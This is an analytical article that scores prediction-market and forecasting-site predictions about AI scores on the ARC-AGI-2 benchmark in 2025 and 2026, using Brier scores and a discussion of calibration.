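The inferences seem safe because no score was close to a boundary. The winning score was four points from the nearest edge of its range, and the best known score in June was more than 20 points below the 30% threshold. The main remaining risk is that someone cancelled a market or resolved it incorrectly.

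The top five traders on the 50% market made a combined profit of Ṁ20,303, according to Manifold, including Ṁ6,458 for the top trader.

### The same thresholds under three readings

On the day the 50% market resolved NO, a refinement system that the startup Poetiq had built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a verified score of 54%. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), Poetiq's software has the model write code to solve a puzzle, runs the code, checks the result and has the model fix any errors. It then combines several independent runs.

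Gemini 3 Pro alone scored 31% at $0.81 per task. Adding Poetiq's software raised the score by 23 points and the cost to about $31 per task, roughly 150 times NVARC's cost.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the best verified commercial model on that day, scoring 37.6% at $2.20 per task. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) gives a score of 45% for Gemini 3 Deep Think, a slower version of Google's model, at $77.16 per task. ARC Prize probably left Deep Think out of the comparison because Google had not yet released it. No commercial model had reached 50% without added software.

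Six days later, on 11 December, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which scored 52.9%. The Pro version scored 54.2% at $15.72 per task, according to an ARC Prize post that a trader quoted on Manifold.

The table shows which thresholds AI had reached by 31 December 2025, depending on what counts:

| Threshold | Contest winner (24.03%) | Single commercial model (54.2%) | Any verified system (54.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
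| 25% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 30% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 50% | No | Yes, on 11 December | Yes, by 5 December |
| 70% | No | No | No |
| 85% | No | No | No |

The answers for the contest winner differ from the others at 25%, 30% and 50%. The "No" at 25% could almost as easily have been a "Yes", because NVARC fell short by about one puzzle out of 120, well within the four-percentage-point standard deviation that comes from the choice of puzzles.

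On 25 December, The Decoder reported that Poetiq had reached 75% with GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, for under $8 per task. This does not conflict with the 70% row, because Poetiq ran the test on the public puzzles, which the underlying model may have seen in training, and the foundation had not verified the score on its hidden set.

Poetiq's previous best was about 60% on the public puzzles and a verified 54% on the hidden ones. If the new system also lost six points on the hidden puzzles, it would score 69%. So the public result doesn't show whether a system that existed in 2025 could have passed 70%.

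Even the verified scores may partly reflect familiarity with the benchmark. ARC Prize's test software presents grids as arrays of numbers and mentions neither ARC nor colours. Yet Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning used green for 3 and magenta for 6, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model had been trained on ARC data, but could not tell how much this had helped. A leaderboard question would still have paid out on the score.

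### Scoring the prices

The Brier score is a common measure of forecast accuracy. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where YES counts as 1 and NO as 0. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always gets 0.25. When the outcome is NO, the score is the square of the price. The last column below shows what the same prices would have scored if the answer had been YES, as it was for commercial models and refinement systems.

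| Price of the 50% market | Score for NO (actual) | Score for YES |
|---|---|---|
| 38% (spring) | 0.144 | 0.384 |
| 20% (by 24 May) | 0.040 | 0.640 |
| 16% (by 13 September) | 0.026 | 0.706 |
| 6% (by 30 October) | 0.004 | 0.884 |

All four prices did better than a forecast of 50%, and later prices did better than earlier ones. But when the answer is NO, a lower price always scores better, whether or not the trader had good reasons for it. Suppose the true chance in September really was 16%. A trader who said so would score 0.026 if the answer was NO and 0.706 if it was YES, for an average of

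0.84 × 0.026 + 0.16 × 0.706 ≈ 0.134.

The actual score was 0.026, which any forecaster who said 16% would get if the likelier outcome happened, whether they were perfectly calibrated, overconfident or underconfident.

The companion market did worse. In mid-September, its traders put 23% on the correct range and 33% on the one above it. The median of their distribution was about 37%, 13 points above the winning score. The market's squared errors, summed over all ten ranges, came to 0.74, not much better than the 0.90 from putting 10% on each range.

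Still, the result was not an extreme surprise. The companion market gave about a 13% chance to a score of 24% or lower, assuming the probability within each range is spread evenly. Even if the traders' odds were exactly right, a result that far down the forecast distribution would occur about once in every seven or eight questions.

Forecasters on Good Judgment Open put 54% on the correct range, and the same calculation gives them a score of 0.31. (Equal probabilities on their eight ranges would have scored 0.875.) But the two questions used different ranges, and the Good Judgment forecast is from early November, just after the contest ended, so it reflects about seven more weeks of information than the September copy of the companion market.

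The gap is also large for a score below 30%, a threshold that both questions shared. Manifold traders gave it about a 27% chance, and Good Judgment forecasters gave it about 69%. The Good Judgment forecast was clearly better, but it was made later, and it's impossible to say how much of the improvement came from better judgment and how much from waiting. It also had only 17 forecasters, while the site's older questions averaged 154.

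The median forecast on Metaculus was 23.95%, almost exactly NVARC's final score. The match is a coincidence, because the question was about the leading score on the public standings on 31 August, two months before the deadline and on a different set of puzzles. The surviving copy of the question was unresolved, so there is no outcome to score the forecast against. If Giotto.ai had already reached 27.08% by 31 August, the answer was slightly above the forecasters' middle range of 21.96% to 26.68%. If it reached that score later, the median may have been very accurate.

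### Too few questions to measure calibration

Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 16% chance happen about 16% of the time. One question cannot show this. A NO was likely whether the true chance was 16% or 6%: its probability was 84% in one case and 94% in the other. Seeing a NO therefore favours the lower figure by a factor of only

0.94 / 0.84 ≈ 1.12.

Even against the spring price of 38%, the factor is only about 1.5. To tell a true rate of 16% from one of 6% with reasonable confidence, one would need around 50 independent questions. (With n questions, the standard error is the square root of 0.16 × 0.84 / n, which falls to about five percentage points at n = 54. The two rates are then two standard errors apart.)

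The other ARC-AGI-2 markets add little evidence about how good the forecasts were, because their outcomes were not independent. NVARC's score of 24.03% settled the 50% market, the companion market, the Grand Prize market and the Good Judgment question. The two questions with June deadlines both depended on the best AI score in the first three months. The six questions therefore covered only about two separate events, and those were related because both depended on how hard the new puzzles were for AI.

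The markets also had many of the same traders. Bayesian and TimothyJohnson5c16 each created one of the main markets and commented on the other's. If a few active traders shared a mistaken view of the contest, that view could have affected every price.

### Both tracks in 2026

Commercial models improved quickly after the markets closed. In February 2026, a new version of Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2. In March, The Decoder described the benchmark as effectively saturated, largely because of software built around the models.

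Some traders missed the February jump. On a Manifold market about whether any model would pass 90% before April 2026, an automated trader bought NO several times with 43 days left. It put the chance at around 5%, arguing that the best score was 54% and that a 36-point gain would need a breakthrough. After another user pointed out that Deep Think had already scored 84.6%, the automated trader raised its estimate to about 40% and sold some of its position.

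With 27 days left, an automated trader again bet NO, this time on the grounds that the best single-model scores were in the "30-50% range".

The open-source contest took until late 2026 to catch up. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported that four teams had passed 85% on the private set when the foundation released its results on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, a result also reported in EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Tufa Labs, whose MindsAI team had scored 12.64% a year earlier, came second.

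Contest entries still had to be open source and run without an internet connection. In December 2025, ARC Prize said that high accuracy had become mostly an engineering problem, but that reaching it cheaply still required new scientific ideas. Either researchers found those ideas within a year, or engineering achieved more than ARC Prize expected.

The Manifold market *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* had 83 traders and stood at 45% in a copy from around spring 2026. One automated trader put the chance at about 12%, citing the 61-point gap between NVARC's 24% score and the threshold. It also argued that the launch of ARC-AGI-3 implied the foundation expected the prize to go unclaimed.

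ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* explains that 2026 was the benchmark's last year in an official Kaggle contest, so the foundation had decided to award the grand prize to the top score, even if it was below 85%. The market required 85% but, like the one for 2025, also accepted a binding commitment to pay. If the winner had scored 60%, traders could have argued for either answer.

Chen's 91.25% meets the stricter condition, so the market should resolve YES. If it does, the 45% price gets a Brier score of about 0.30, slightly worse than a forecast of 50%, and the automated trader's 12% forecast gets 0.77.
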